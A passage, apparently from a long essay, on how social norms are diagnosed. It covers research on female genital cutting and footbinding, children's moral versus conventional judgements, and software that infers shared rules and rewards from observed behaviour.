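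Recent experiments on climate change fit this pattern. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) found that people in 11 countries underestimated how many of their compatriots believe that humans are causing climate change. The gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. Giving people the true figures may have made them slightly more willing to voice their opinions, but otherwise had almost no effect.

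*Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs* (Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,801 people in Germany. A random half saw a summary of national polls. Two weeks later, they still gave higher estimates of public support for climate action than the others did, but their own attitudes and plans had barely changed.

We should not expect someone to change her opinion just because she learns that others share it. The lack of effect on people's plans is more informative, since those plans would change if people had been holding back for fear of disapproval. Most Germans probably have other reasons, such as cost, for not flying less or not buying an electric car. Correcting beliefs about what others think can change the behavior only of people who already want to do something but refrain because of what they think others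 would say.

### What the husbands wanted

Some of the men in Riyadh were in that position. If the chart put nobody off, about nine in every 100 men would have signed their wives up only if they saw it. For these men, the disapproval they expected outweighed whatever they hoped to gain from the service. They may have feared gossip or simply wanted their neighbours' good opinion. Either way, their wives' staying at home was evidence that the men wanted to avoid disapproval, not that they or their neighbours approved of the rule.

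We can infer less about the 68 per cent of men who saw the chart and still took the $5. Some may have worried about relatives who were not in the room, and others may have had wives who did not want a job or already worked from home.

Most men supported women going out to work in Riyadh but not in the Bangladeshi villages. Learning this required asking people in private what they thought, because counting the women who went out to work would not have shown it.

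## Female genital cutting: a dispute over which kind of regularity it is

Some husbands in Riyadh kept their wives at home because they overestimated how many neighbours would disapprove. Many campaigns against female genital cutting assume that parents are in a similar position and would leave their daughters uncut if they expected other families to do the same. Researchers disagree about how often that is true.

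The World Health Organization defines female genital cutting as any procedure that removes or injures part of the external female genitals for non-medical reasons. In infibulation, the most severe form, the cutter removes tissue and closes the wound, leaving only a small opening. Cutting has no known health benefits and can cause lasting pain, infection, infertility and death in childbirth. Most girls who undergo it are young children.

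### Footbinding and the marriage market

The political scientist Gerry Mackie came to the subject through Chinese footbinding. For centuries, families bent young girls' toes under their feet and bandaged them tightly, which caused years of pain and left many women largely housebound. Imperial edicts failed to stop it, but when it did end, it ended fast. In Tinghsien, a rural area south of Beijing, the rate fell from 94 per cent in 1899 to zero in 1919. (These figures presumably describe girls of the usual age for binding, since the older women still had bound feet.)

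Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that footbinding and infibulation are conventions that depend on marriage. He suggests they began as ways for very rich men to control large numbers of wives and concubines, and spread as other families tried to marry their daughters upwards. Those conditions later disappeared, but by then men expected a respectable bride to have bound feet, or to be cut. A family that stopped alone would risk leaving its daughter unmarried, but if all families stopped together, the girls could marry without the injury. Keeping the practice and abandoning it together are both stable outcomes, like driving on the left and driving on the right, but abandoning it is much better.

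Mackie compares this to a theatre where the whole audience stands. Anyone who sat down alone could not see the stage. But if a column of people sat down together, they would be more comfortable and still see part of the stage, and they would have a reason to persuade their neighbours to join them.

Chinese reformers did something similar. They formed societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise helped ensure that the daughters would find husbands.

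Mackie also cites a 1980 survey of Somali university students. Of the 70 women, 60 per cent thought the practice should end, yet 66 per cent planned to cut their own daughters, so at least 26 per cent must have planned to continue a practice they thought should end. Mackie takes this as a sure sign of a bad convention. The answers show that many of the women expected to act against their own opinion, but they may have feared their relatives' anger as much as their daughters not finding husbands.

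The evidence from China is also disputed. The anthropologist Hill Gates found that people in her surveys rarely remembered any campaigns against footbinding. She argues that the practice declined because factory goods replaced the textiles that women with bound feet had made at home. Mackie replied that the campaigns may have reached rural people indirectly. If Gates is right, the speed of the change is weaker evidence of what pledges can achieve.

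### Public declarations

In 1998 Mackie learned that villagers in Malicounda, Senegal, had invented a similar pledge without knowing about his article, and that nearby villages were following them. Tostan, which runs a three-year education programme in West Africa, lets villages declare publicly that they have stopped cutting. According to Orchid Project's *Social Mobilisation Evaluation* (2017), almost 8,000 communities had abandoned the practice as a result. This is the programme's own figure, and a declaration does not prove that every family in the village has stopped.

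Mackie and LeJeune (2009), in *Social Dynamics of Abandonment of Harmful Practices*, explain why the declaration has to be public. Parents may privately decide to stop if enough others do, but each family still expects the rest to continue. A public commitment, made after long discussion among families who intermarry, shows each family that the others have changed their minds.

### A test in Sudan

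Efferson, Vogt and colleagues pointed out in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (2015) that nobody had clearly shown that cutting follows the pattern this account predicts. A fuller manuscript, *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, describes their model.

Suppose that a successful marriage is worth *b* to a family, that cutting costs it *c*, and that a marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. If a share *q* of families cut, then cutting is worth *qb* − *c* on average and not cutting is worth (1 − *q*)*b*. The two are equal when

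*q* = (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*).

If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, this threshold is 60 per cent. When 70 per cent of families cut, cutting is worth 5 and not cutting is worth 3, so more families will start cutting. When 50 per cent cut, the values reverse and more families will stop. A group of families who marry one another should therefore end up with a rate close to zero or close to 100 per cent. A campaign only has to push the rate below the threshold for the remaining families to stop on their own.

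The researchers tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira in 2013. They did not want to rely on parents' answers, because parents might say what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. Families in Gezira usually cut girls by the summer before they start school. They put henna on a girl's feet at that time and at no other in her early life, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the feet of nearly all the girls who were starting school, about 2,300. During a routine examination, doctors also asked each girl whether she was "purified", the usual local term for being cut.

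In one community, the estimated rate was 100 per cent. Rates in the others were spread smoothly between the extremes, with no gap between communities that cut and those that did not.

A village might contain one group that cuts and another that doesn't, each marrying within itself. So the researchers asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. Both answers came up in every community. Even when the researchers' model let families sort themselves into separate groups in this way, it predicted that a village would not remain mixed.

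They also gave 2,260 adults a computer test that measures how readily people associate drawings of cut and uncut girls with good or bad words. If two opposing norms existed side by side, the scores should have formed two clusters, but they formed only one.

Efferson and colleagues conclude that families in Gezira are not collectively trapped in the way the simple model describes. Some families everywhere said marriage mattered, so the researchers do not claim that it is irrelevant. Vogt warned in a University of Zurich statement that a declaration might simply gather families already inclined to stop cutting. But Efferson told the journalist Dewedar that the study had not tested any campaigns, so it could not show which ones work.

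### What survives of the convention account

Mackie had widened his theory before the Sudanese results appeared. He and LeJeune wrote in 2009 that cutting could persist as a marriage convention, a social norm, or both, and that religion, rites of passage and ideas of female honour could reinforce it. If neighbours tease an uncut girl and look down on her family, her parents may feel pressure to have her cut even if she could easily find a husband. The Sudanese study is much stronger evidence against the marriage convention than against this kind of pressure.

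Another defence is that researchers may have studied a group other than the one whose behaviour matters to a family. Orchid Project's *Commentary on article in Nature Ecology and Evolution* (2017) objected that a different study treated an ethnic group as if it were the group parents consider. A village could be the wrong group too. The computer test partly avoids this problem because it does not require researchers to know who belongs to which group. But it assumes that people come to like the norm they live under, and most of the men in Riyadh privately disagreed with theirs.

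The simple model also assumes that *b* and *c* are the same for every family. Suppose instead that 30 families in a village of 100 always cut, 30 never do, and 40 cut only if at least half of the village does. The rate can then settle at either 30 or 70 per cent. If these proportions vary from village to village, the rates could be spread as smoothly as they were in Gezira, even though many families base their decision on what they expect others to do.

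This preserves the idea that some families depend on one another, but it means that a declaration in such a village could change the behaviour of at most 40 families, and campaigners could no longer expect the practice to disappear once they had passed a threshold.

### Films, corrected beliefs and milder cutting

The Sudan team then drew on the disagreement it had found to make four 90-minute films about a Sudanese family, which Efferson, Vogt and Fehr describe in *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*. One film did not mention cutting. In the other three, relatives argued about it: one film covered health, religion and femininity, one covered marriage prospects, and one covered both. The researchers showed the films in 122 communities and tested viewers' attitudes about a week later. The film with both kinds of argument had the clearest effect, moving attitudes in favour of uncut girls by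 about 0.11 on a scale from −2 to 2. This suggests private values and marriage both matter to people, but the researchers did not measure whether fewer girls were cut.

In a field experiment in Somalia, Gulesci, Ferreira and colleagues corrected some communities' beliefs about how many people supported infibulation, and gave others a chance to make a public declaration. Correcting beliefs reduced the probability of infibulation by 39 per cent two years later. The declaration alone had no effect, except in communities where people already believed that many others wanted to stop. Combining the two did no better than correcting beliefs alone.

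This supports the view that expectations sustain infibulation in Somalia, but it also suggests that a public event is not enough if parents still think their neighbours oppose change.

Many of the Somali families turned to a milder form of cutting known as Sunna. Research from Somalia, summarised in VoxDev's *Female genital mutilation*, suggests that a milder form can become the new norm. Gulesci and colleagues are more hopeful because parents whose beliefs they had corrected were more likely to plan to leave their younger daughters uncut, though plans are weaker evidence than what parents later do.

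Mackie's 1996 article includes an earlier case of such a shift, in a village in northern Sudan where families switched from infibulation to a less severe form of cutting around 1969. Some infibulated women stayed unmarried while their younger sisters and cousins, who had the milder form, found husbands. Marriage seems to have mattered a good deal there, but the new convention still required cutting.

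### How to diagnose the practice

To classify cutting, researchers can adapt Bicchieri's survey questions about early marriage. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, researchers outside the laboratory usually have to rely on questionnaires, because they cannot easily change what people expect. The survey would have five steps:

1. **Ask what parents do.** Are their daughters cut, and do they plan to cut the younger ones?
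2. **Ask what they expect others to do.** Out of 100 families whose opinion matters to them, how many cut?
3. **Ask what they think right.** Should parents cut their daughters?
4. **Ask what they think others think right.** How many of those 100 families would say that parents should?
5. **Ask what they would do if their expectations changed.** Would they still cut if most families stopped? Would they if most families thought it wrong? It is important to change one thing at a time.

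Parents who would have their daughters cut regardless of what others do or think are following a moral or religious rule if they think cutting is a duty, and a custom if they just think it is healthier or cleaner. Parents who would stop if others stopped, whatever others think is right, are following a convention or some other descriptive norm. Parents who have their daughters cut only if they expect others to do it and also expect others to think they should are following a social norm.

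The result for a village will usually be a set of proportions. In the Hear This Idea interview *Cristina Bicchieri on Social Norms and the Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri says that most people's choices depend on others, with small minorities at either end who ignore them. She adds that a social norm is much easier to change than a moral or religious rule. The survey has to test whether most parents who cut are responding to others.

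Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues (2025), in *Does it matter what others think?*, asked 3,145 Ethiopian parents questions that cover most of these steps. Of these parents, 41 per cent agreed that girls in their village should be cut, but on average they guessed that about half of the village agreed. Nearly half of those who disagreed had a cut daughter. Some may have changed their minds after the cutting, so it is more telling that, among those who disagreed and had uncut daughters, about a quarter planned to cut at least one.

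Parents who overestimated support were also more likely to plan to cut, but this may be because people who favour a practice assume that others do too. To test whether beliefs about others influenced the plans, the researchers told a random two-thirds of a smaller group how many people in a nearby community opposed cutting. Among fathers, the share who planned to cut a daughter fell by 8 percentage points, from 36 per cent. Mothers' plans did not change. Fathers' reported beliefs about their neighbours did not change either, which is odd if the message worked by changing those beliefs. The result for fathers' plans also rests on only 246 fathers, and it weakened when the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

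### What parents say to strangers

The fifth step is hardest where everyone cuts. Mackie and LeJeune cite interviews with 223 women in Mali, many of whom had never considered that a girl could be left uncut. Such a woman may not know what she would do if her neighbours stopped. The Ethiopian organisation KMG showed people the alternative by holding public weddings for uncut women. About 2,000 people came to the first, where 317 uncut girls were bridesmaids. Guests at such a wedding can afterwards give a better-informed answer about marriage.

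People may also tell outsiders what the outsiders want to hear. In *False Commitments*, Cloward found that some people in Kenya hid their real views on cutting for psychological or material reasons. In Ethiopia, the share of parents in the experiment who said girls should be cut fell from 52 to about 15 per cent in two and a half years, even though the control group had received no message. Attitudes may have changed that fast, or parents may have become more careful about what they said. Their scores on a test of how much they wanted to make a good impression rose over the same period.

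Gichohi and colleagues still think that misreporting was limited. Husbands and wives gave similar answers when interviewed separately, and a list experiment like the one in Saudi Arabia found no sign of misreporting. The AEA RCT Registry entry *Correcting Misperceptions About FGM* describes another team's plan to use list experiments to correct beliefs in Bamako, Mali, between July and October 2026. These methods can protect people who want to hide their opinions, but they don't make answers more reliable when people don't know what they would do.

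### Two villages with the same rate

In each of two hypothetical villages, A and B, 70 of the 100 families cut their daughters and 30 never would. Families in both villages look for marriage partners throughout the district and care what people there think.

In village A, 10 families cut because they are convinced that their religion requires it. The other 60 do so only because they believe that most families in the district cut and think it right. In village B, all 70 are acting on religious conviction. A reliable survey would find the following:

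| | Village A | Village B |
|---|---|---|
| **Families that cut** | 70 | 70 |
| **Average guess of the share in the district that cut** | 70% | 70% |
| **Families that think cutting is right** | 10 | 70 |
| **Average guess of the share in the district that think so** | 70% | 70% |
| **Families that would stop if their expectations changed** | 60 | 0 |

Now a radio station truthfully reports that only 30 per cent of parents in the district think girls should be cut, and everyone believes it. In village A, 60 families stop because they no longer hold one of the beliefs their choice depended on, and 10 continue. In village B, people revise their guesses in the same way, but all 70 families continue.

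Suppose that, instead of the radio report, respected preachers explain that the religion does not require cutting, and persuade half of the convinced families to stop. In village A only five families stop, so 65 still cut. In village B the number still cutting falls to 35.

A preference learner given only the original behaviour would treat the villages alike. Under the earlier model of human error, with β equal to 1, it would estimate for both that the reward for cutting exceeds the reward for not cutting by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. It would then predict that 70 families would cut after the radio report, which is right for village B but 60 too high for village A. If it updated its estimate afterwards, it would infer that parents in village A had come to dislike cutting, when most of them had never thought it right.

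### Whose preference is it?

Even a learner that understood the parents perfectly would not know what their daughters wanted. In the model that Efferson and colleagues tested, *c* is the cost to the family, and the girl's pain and risk of death count only as part of it. If parents cut because *b* is greater than *c*, their choice shows how they weigh their daughter's injury against her marriage, which she might weigh very differently.

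Many girls are cut too young to have a say. In the Afar region of Ethiopia, 90 per cent of cut women report that they were cut before they were five. Asking them as adults is of limited help because they have nothing to compare their experience with. Mackie describes infibulated women in Sudan who told a researcher that they urinated normally, and then explained that it took about 15 minutes.

In the part of Ethiopia where KMG works, girls usually face cutting between the ages of 12 and 18. The organisation sets up committees of uncut adolescents, who talk to their friends, families and schools about it. These girls can say what they want while it can still affect the outcome, but a learner that treated each family as a single decision-maker could not record their preferences separately.

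## Children's judgements about hitting: moral norms and mere rules

Parents who think cutting is a duty, and would do it whatever their neighbours did or thought, are following a moral norm in Bicchieri's sense. In *The Rules We Live By*, she writes that moral norms demand unconditional commitment, at least in principle. She says she would avoid killing people she deeply dislikes even in a world without rules or rights, because she would still find the idea of taking a life repugnant.

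Someone committed in this way may know that others expect her not to kill, but that is not why she refrains from killing. If she finds their expectation reasonable, it is because she finds the rule reasonable. Whether a norm is moral therefore depends on a person's attitude to it, so the same rule can be a moral norm for one person and a social norm for another.

Bicchieri admits that such commitments can give way. She thinks that in a community where murder happened daily and most people condoned it, a newcomer would probably resist the violence at first, then react to it, and finally take part, with complacency replacing her guilt. Bicchieri cites the testimony of concentration camp survivors and the recollections of SS officers.

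This seems to make even the rule against killing conditional on what others do, but the change happens differently. Someone who pays her dues only if others do can stop on the day she learns that they have stopped, and will think she has a good reason. The newcomer at first rejects "everyone does it" as an excuse, and kills only after long experience has changed what she wants. If researchers changed her expectations for an hour when she first arrived, they would correctly find that her commitment was unconditional at that time.

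Bicchieri's view of justice is more controversial. David Hume argued that people have a moral obligation to follow the rules of justice only if they expect others to. Bicchieri agrees, and concludes that these rules are social norms. She sees no value in rules for dividing goods apart from their role in a particular society. In some traditional societies, for example, everyone involved accepts a division by rank as just.

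Many people would say that justice is at the heart of morality, and Bicchieri can partly agree. She classifies norms by people's attitudes, so fairness is a moral norm for anyone who would be fair whatever others did. Her claim is then about what most people are like, and it gets some support from the dictators who gave less after learning that others had kept the money.

### Asking children about rules

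The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that children up to about six understand wrong behaviour simply as behaviour that gets punished. His student Elliot Turiel disagreed. From the 1970s, Turiel, Larry Nucci and others tested the idea with a task that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The child hears a short story in which, say, one pupil hits another, or a pupil wears pyjamas to school.
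2. The researcher asks whether this was wrong.
3. The researcher asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or the school had no rule against it.
4. The researcher asks whether it would be wrong in another school or another country.
5. The researcher asks why it is wrong.

Most children said that hitting, stealing and breaking other people's things would be wrong everywhere, even with permission, and their usual reason was that someone gets hurt. They thought that wearing pyjamas, chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Most children drew this distinction by their fourth birthday, and many earlier. Kohlberg was therefore wrong to think that young children treat all rules alike.

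The third question resembles Bicchieri's counterfactual test, but a child who hears that the teacher allows hitting may still believe her classmates disapprove. She is also judging whether hitting would be wrong, and may not be thinking about whether she would do it.

The two kinds of offence in the stories may also differ in seriousness. In a 2002 conference paper, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported that when they matched the offences for seriousness, children no longer told the two kinds apart. If that result holds up, some children may have been responding to how bad an act seemed rather than to the kind of rule it broke.

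### Offences that hurt nobody

Turiel holds that moral rules concern harm, justice and rights. The anthropologist Richard Shweder challenged this with a study in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar. Hindus there thought it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish, or for a son to eat chicken the day after his father's death, and their answers suggested they saw these rules as more than conventions. Americans saw nothing wrong with either act.

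Turiel and his colleagues replied that the two groups disagreed about the facts. Many people in Bhubaneswar believed that the chicken would keep the father's soul from salvation. They also believed that fish would arouse the widow's sexual appetite, and that acting on it would offend her husband's spirit. On this view, Indians and Americans may care equally about harm and differ only in what they think causes it, which an observer could not learn by recording only what widows ate.

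Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to rule out this explanation. Their participants were 360 richer and poorer adults and children living in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife. The researchers told them about private acts meant to be offensive but harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or eating the family dog after a car had killed it, and asked whether anyone was hurt.

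Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral wrongs, and their emotional reactions predicted this better than how harmful they thought the acts were. Social class made much more difference than the city people lived in.

But Haidt and his colleagues judged whether people moralised an act partly by whether they wanted to stop or punish it, and people punish breaches of convention too. The researchers also did not ask whether an authority could make the act acceptable. More recently, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked people in Mongolia and China questions much closer to Turiel's. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many of the acts they themselves called harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as open because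 few studies have been this careful.

Other researchers have defended the importance of harm. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that people thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his water before drinking it, even if the host allowed it, and Nichols attributed this to disgust. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71 per cent of participants said the spitting had affected the other guests. Royzman (2011) reports that perceived harm predicted judgements of such cases better than negative feelings did.

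In 1991, Turiel's own team found that many American students judged incest wrong in every country, whatever the law, but explained this by appealing to custom, religion or human nature. The researchers reserved the word "moral" for clearer cases. The dispute is therefore partly about how to use that word, and Bicchieri's definition of a moral norm avoids it by not mentioning harm. A widow who would refuse fish out of duty, even if nobody else refused it or cared, is following a moral norm in Bicchieri's sense, whether or not she thinks eating it would hurt anyone.

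### Harm that people excuse

In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) tested whether people condemn harmful acts whatever the authorities say, as we would expect if harm is what makes a rule moral. Earlier researchers had nearly always asked about playground offences, even when questioning imprisoned murderers. Kelly and colleagues gave 1,635 adults a wider range of cases online.

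In one case, a sergeant threatens and beats elite trainees to prepare them for interrogation by an enemy. Each participant judged a case twice, once with the act prohibited and once with no prohibition. The last column shows the difference between the two figures, and at least that share of participants changed their answer.

| Act | "OK" if not prohibited | "OK" if prohibited | Changed their answer |
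|---|---|---|---|
| **Abusing military trainees** | 58% | 9% | At least 49% |
| **Hitting** | 52% | 14% | At least 38% |
| **Spanking a pupil** | 44% | 5% | At least 39% |
| **Whipping a sailor** | 22% | 6% | At least 16% |
| **Abusing a prisoner** | 15% | 1% | At least 14% |
| **Pulling hair** | 14% | 4% | At least 10% |

Participants' judgements also depended on when the act took place. About half accepted an officer giving a drunken sailor five lashes 300 years ago, but only about one in ten accepted it on a modern ship.

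Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza objected that people treat a harmful act as wrong regardless of authority only if they see it as unjust or a violation of someone's rights. Someone who thinks commandos need rough training may see no injustice in it, and condemn the sergeant only for disobeying orders. When Sousa and his colleagues repeated part of the study, they got the same result for the trainees. But only 16 per cent condemned the modern whipping and excused the old one, compared with 41 per cent in the original.

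Stich, Fessler and Kelly (2009), in *On the Morality of Harm*, replied that some rights are local. For example, a 15-year-old could get a driving licence in New Zealand but not in India, and the New Zealand parliament could change that law. So, they argued, Sousa and his colleagues must mean rights that people regard as universal. But anyone who thinks whipping violates a universal right already accepts that it is wrong everywhere, and would be irrational to deny it when asked. Both sets of results count against the simple view that people condemn any harmful offence regardless of time, place or authority.

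Daniel Fessler and colleagues later studied seven societies and found that people judged harmful acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. Critics have disputed the analysis, and people can judge an act less bad but still wrong. Someone who excuses an officer for a whipping 300 years ago may still be firmly committed to never whipping anyone herself.

### The reasons behind a judgement

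In the 2011 article *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the philosopher Nicholas Southwood argues that moral and conventional judgements differ in their grounds, rather than in their form or subject. He proposes that conventional judgements, unlike moral ones, rest at least partly on a social practice. On this view, a child who says that hitting is wrong because it hurts is making a moral judgement, while a child who says it is wrong because it is against the school rules is making a conventional one.

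A practice can still matter to a moral judgement indirectly. Suppose someone says it is wrong to drive on the left in France because it could kill people. Driving on the left is dangerous there because the French drive on the right, but her basic reason is that one should not endanger others. If her basic reason were instead that people don't drive on the left in France, her judgement would be conventional.

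William Edmundson, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, raises the case of an Oxford or Cambridge don who objects to passing the port to the right. The don might defend the custom by appealing only to some general value, yet we might still want to call his judgement conventional. Southwood answers that such a defence leaves out people's attachment to the practice as their own.

Southwood's proposal explains why Turiel's fifth question is useful. A child's answer about the teacher's permission shows whether she thinks the rule depends on authority, and her reasons may show what else she thinks it depends on. But people may give reasons that sound good instead of the ones that led to their judgement.

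### Two vegetarians

Behaviour that passes Bicchieri's counterfactual test is the best evidence of an unconditional preference, but that preference need not be moral. Brushing one's teeth and wearing a winter coat also pass the test.

Suppose Ana and Beth never eat meat. Ana dislikes the taste, and Beth thinks it wrong to kill animals for food. Each would still avoid meat if she were the only vegetarian in the country and everyone thought her foolish. We can tell them apart by asking whether it is wrong to eat meat in a distant country where everyone does it and approves. Ana will say no and Beth will say yes.

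What Ana and Beth eat doesn't show whether they avoid meat out of disgust or conscience. Let *t* be the payment that would just make up for a person's disgust at eating a plate of meat, and *m* the payment that would just make up for her guilt at letting anyone, including herself, eat it. Whether she eats meat herself depends only on *t* + *m*. If *t* is $10 and *m* is 0 for Ana, and *t* is 0 and *m* is $10 for Beth, both would refuse $9 to eat meat and accept $11. (A large enough payment may outweigh even an unconditional preference.) But if each could pay $2 to have a stranger served vegetables instead of meat, only Beth would do so.

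The difference would matter to a system that ordered food for Ana's and Beth's guests. If it had learned only from what Ana and Beth ate, it might order vegetables for Ana's guests for no reason, or order meat for Beth's guests even though Beth objected to buying it.

Choices that affect others do not always show whether someone has a moral objection or only a distaste. Beth might refuse to pay to change a stranger's dinner because she thinks it wrong to interfere. Asking what other people may do can also mislead. Nucci and Turiel found that Orthodox Jewish children thought no authority could cancel certain religious rules, but did not apply those rules to everyone. Such a child might say, as Ana would, that others may eat pork, and still regard avoiding it as her own duty. To tell her apart from Ana, we would need to ask for her reasons, or whether she would mind losing her distaste for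 pork.

### From judgements to choices

Asking people what is wrong lets researchers cover situations they could never create, such as a school that permits hitting, but people may find such situations hard to imagine. Royzman and colleagues found that people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. Some may have been thinking of their own office. The researchers suggested that this could explain the class differences Haidt found, but they did not compare richer and poorer people.

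People also act against their judgements. In 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere contrasted widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States with the tolerant behaviour he had witnessed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A 1969 study of discrimination found that what people believed society expected of them mattered more than what they themselves thought they should do.

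Research on prisoners also suggests that knowing right from wrong is not enough to make people behave well. In 1995, James Blair reported that ten psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish moral from conventional offences. Some philosophers concluded that psychopaths do not really understand morality. But in 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues reported that overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well 109 offenders drew the distinction.

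Judgements can therefore help us interpret a choice, but they are poor substitutes for it. We can use them to distinguish Beth from Ana, but not to measure how much Beth would give up to avoid meat. Similarly, when a four-year-old says that hitting is wrong everywhere, we learn something about how she sees the rule. To learn how much the rule matters to her, we would have to watch what she does when her brother takes her toy and no adult is in the room.

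## A simulated orchard: software that infers rules as well as rewards

In a stag hunt, two hunters can each go after a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare. Suppose each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Like the driving game, this is a coordination game with two equilibria, but here one is better for both players.

In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) consider a learner that sees both players hunt stag. The learner can infer that neither player would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag, but it learns nothing about what either would get if the other chose differently. The same is true when a learner sees only drivers who keep right. They give two other reward functions that fit the stag hunt observation. The table shows one hunter's payoffs, and the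 other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Both hunt stag | Only she hunts hare | Only she hunts stag | Both hunt hare | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original game** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both stag; both hare |
| **First alternative** | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Both stag |
| **Second alternative** | 2 | 2 | −1 | −10 | Both stag; one stag and one hare |

If a learner settled on either alternative and then had to advise a hunter whose partner had switched to hares, it would recommend that she keep hunting stag. Hunting stag alone earns her nothing in the original game, so she would do better to hunt hares too.

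### Learning from mistakes

Freihaut and Ramponi address this problem by studying players who sometimes choose the worse option, as in the earlier model of human error. In their example, the first hunter has a β of 0.5 and the second a β of 1. In equilibrium, the first hunts stag 78 per cent of the time and the second 89 per cent.

Let *x* be how much more a hunter gets from stag than from hare when the other hunts stag, and *y* the same difference when the other hunts hare. The model implies that

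- ln(0.78/0.22) = 0.5(0.89*x* + 0.11*y*) for the first hunter, and
- ln(0.89/0.11) = 0.78*x* + 0.22*y* for the second.

Solving these gives an *x* of about 3 and a *y* of about −1. From these values, the learner can infer that each hunter does best to match the other, and can reject both alternatives in the table.

This works only if the learner is given each hunter's β and the fact that the two have the same rewards. Even then, as with the drivers, it cannot determine whether the hunters would be better off both hunting stag or both hunting hare.

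The method also relies on the game having a single equilibrium, which it does here because the hunters make so many mistakes. If both had a β of 5, there would again be one equilibrium in which they nearly always hunted stag and another in which they nearly always hunted hare.

To narrow down the rewards further, Freihaut and Ramponi consider games in which a player's reward is the sum of two parts, one that depends on her own action and one that depends on the other player's. In zero-sum games of this kind, a learner can recover the rewards up to a constant. But a player with such rewards has the same best action whatever the other player does, so the assumption rules out coordination games and therefore conventions.

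The data needed also grows exponentially with the number of players. If each player has five possible actions, there are 25 possible combinations for two players and nearly ten million for ten.

### Apples, a river and plots of land

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a learner that can explain behaviour by shared rules as well as by rewards. The paper's software agents live in a simulated orchard with a river. Each agent gains 1 for every apple it eats and loses 0.01 for every action. Apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own marked plot, but others can walk into it. An agent's appearance marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

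Rules can help in this world. One forbids agents from taking apples from someone else's plot. Another requires cleaners to clean the river when more than 30 per cent of it is dirty, and a third requires farmers to pay the cleaners in apples. The learner starts with a list of 68 possible rules, including pointless ones such as not moving while facing north.

Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests while mostly following some shared set of rules. It then chooses its own actions by a modified reward,

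*R*′ = *R* − Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ*v*ᵢ.

Here *R* is the ordinary reward, *p*ᵢ is the probability the agent assigns to the group following rule *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the weight it gives to breaking that rule. *v*ᵢ is 1 if the action breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. For prohibitions, *c*ᵢ is 1. An agent that is 60 per cent sure of a rule against taking a neighbour's apples therefore gets 1 − 0.01 − 0.6 = 0.39 from taking one. If it were certain of the rule, it would get −0.01. Working this out for every combination of rules would take too long, so in some experiments the agents ignored a rule until they were 95 per cent sure of it and then treated it as certain.

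Bicchieri's norm-based utility function also subtracts a penalty for breaking a norm. But *p*ᵢ is an empirical expectation, and the agents in the orchard have no normative expectations.

### How an agent infers a rule

When an agent sees another act, it updates its belief in each rule separately by Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × P(action if the rule holds) / P(action if it does not).

It calculates these probabilities with the model of human error, setting β to 1 and counting the later rewards each action is likely to bring.

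Suppose an agent takes two extra steps to avoid an apple on a neighbour's plot. If we ignore later rewards, taking the apple would have been better by 1.02 without a rule, and by only 0.02 with one. The agent would avoid the apple about 27 per cent of the time without a rule and 50 per cent of the time with one, so each detour multiplies the odds of a rule by about 1.87. The learner initially gives each rule a probability of 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. After ten detours, the probability of this rule is more than 95 per cent.

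### What the agents learned

In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn from punishment by trial and error had needed millions. It stayed unsure whether farmers had a duty to pay, giving that rule an average probability of only 0.4. A farmer had to run after its cleaner to pay, and when the farmer failed to do so, the newcomer often inferred that there was no such rule.

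The newcomer also accepted many rules that nobody followed. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the active rules, but only 32 per cent of the rules it accepted were active. When the experienced agents followed only one rule, 6 per cent of the rules it accepted were active.

Some of these errors concerned situations that never arose. The agents kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55 per cent dirty, and the newcomer inferred that moving at such times was forbidden. Other errors arose because the newcomer updated its belief in each rule separately. An agent that cleans the river whenever it is 30 per cent dirty also obeys a rule to clean it at 40 per cent, and the newcomer could not account for the first rule making the second unnecessary.

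The rules did help the group. Agents that followed all five collected more apples in total, and fewer of their apple fields dried up.

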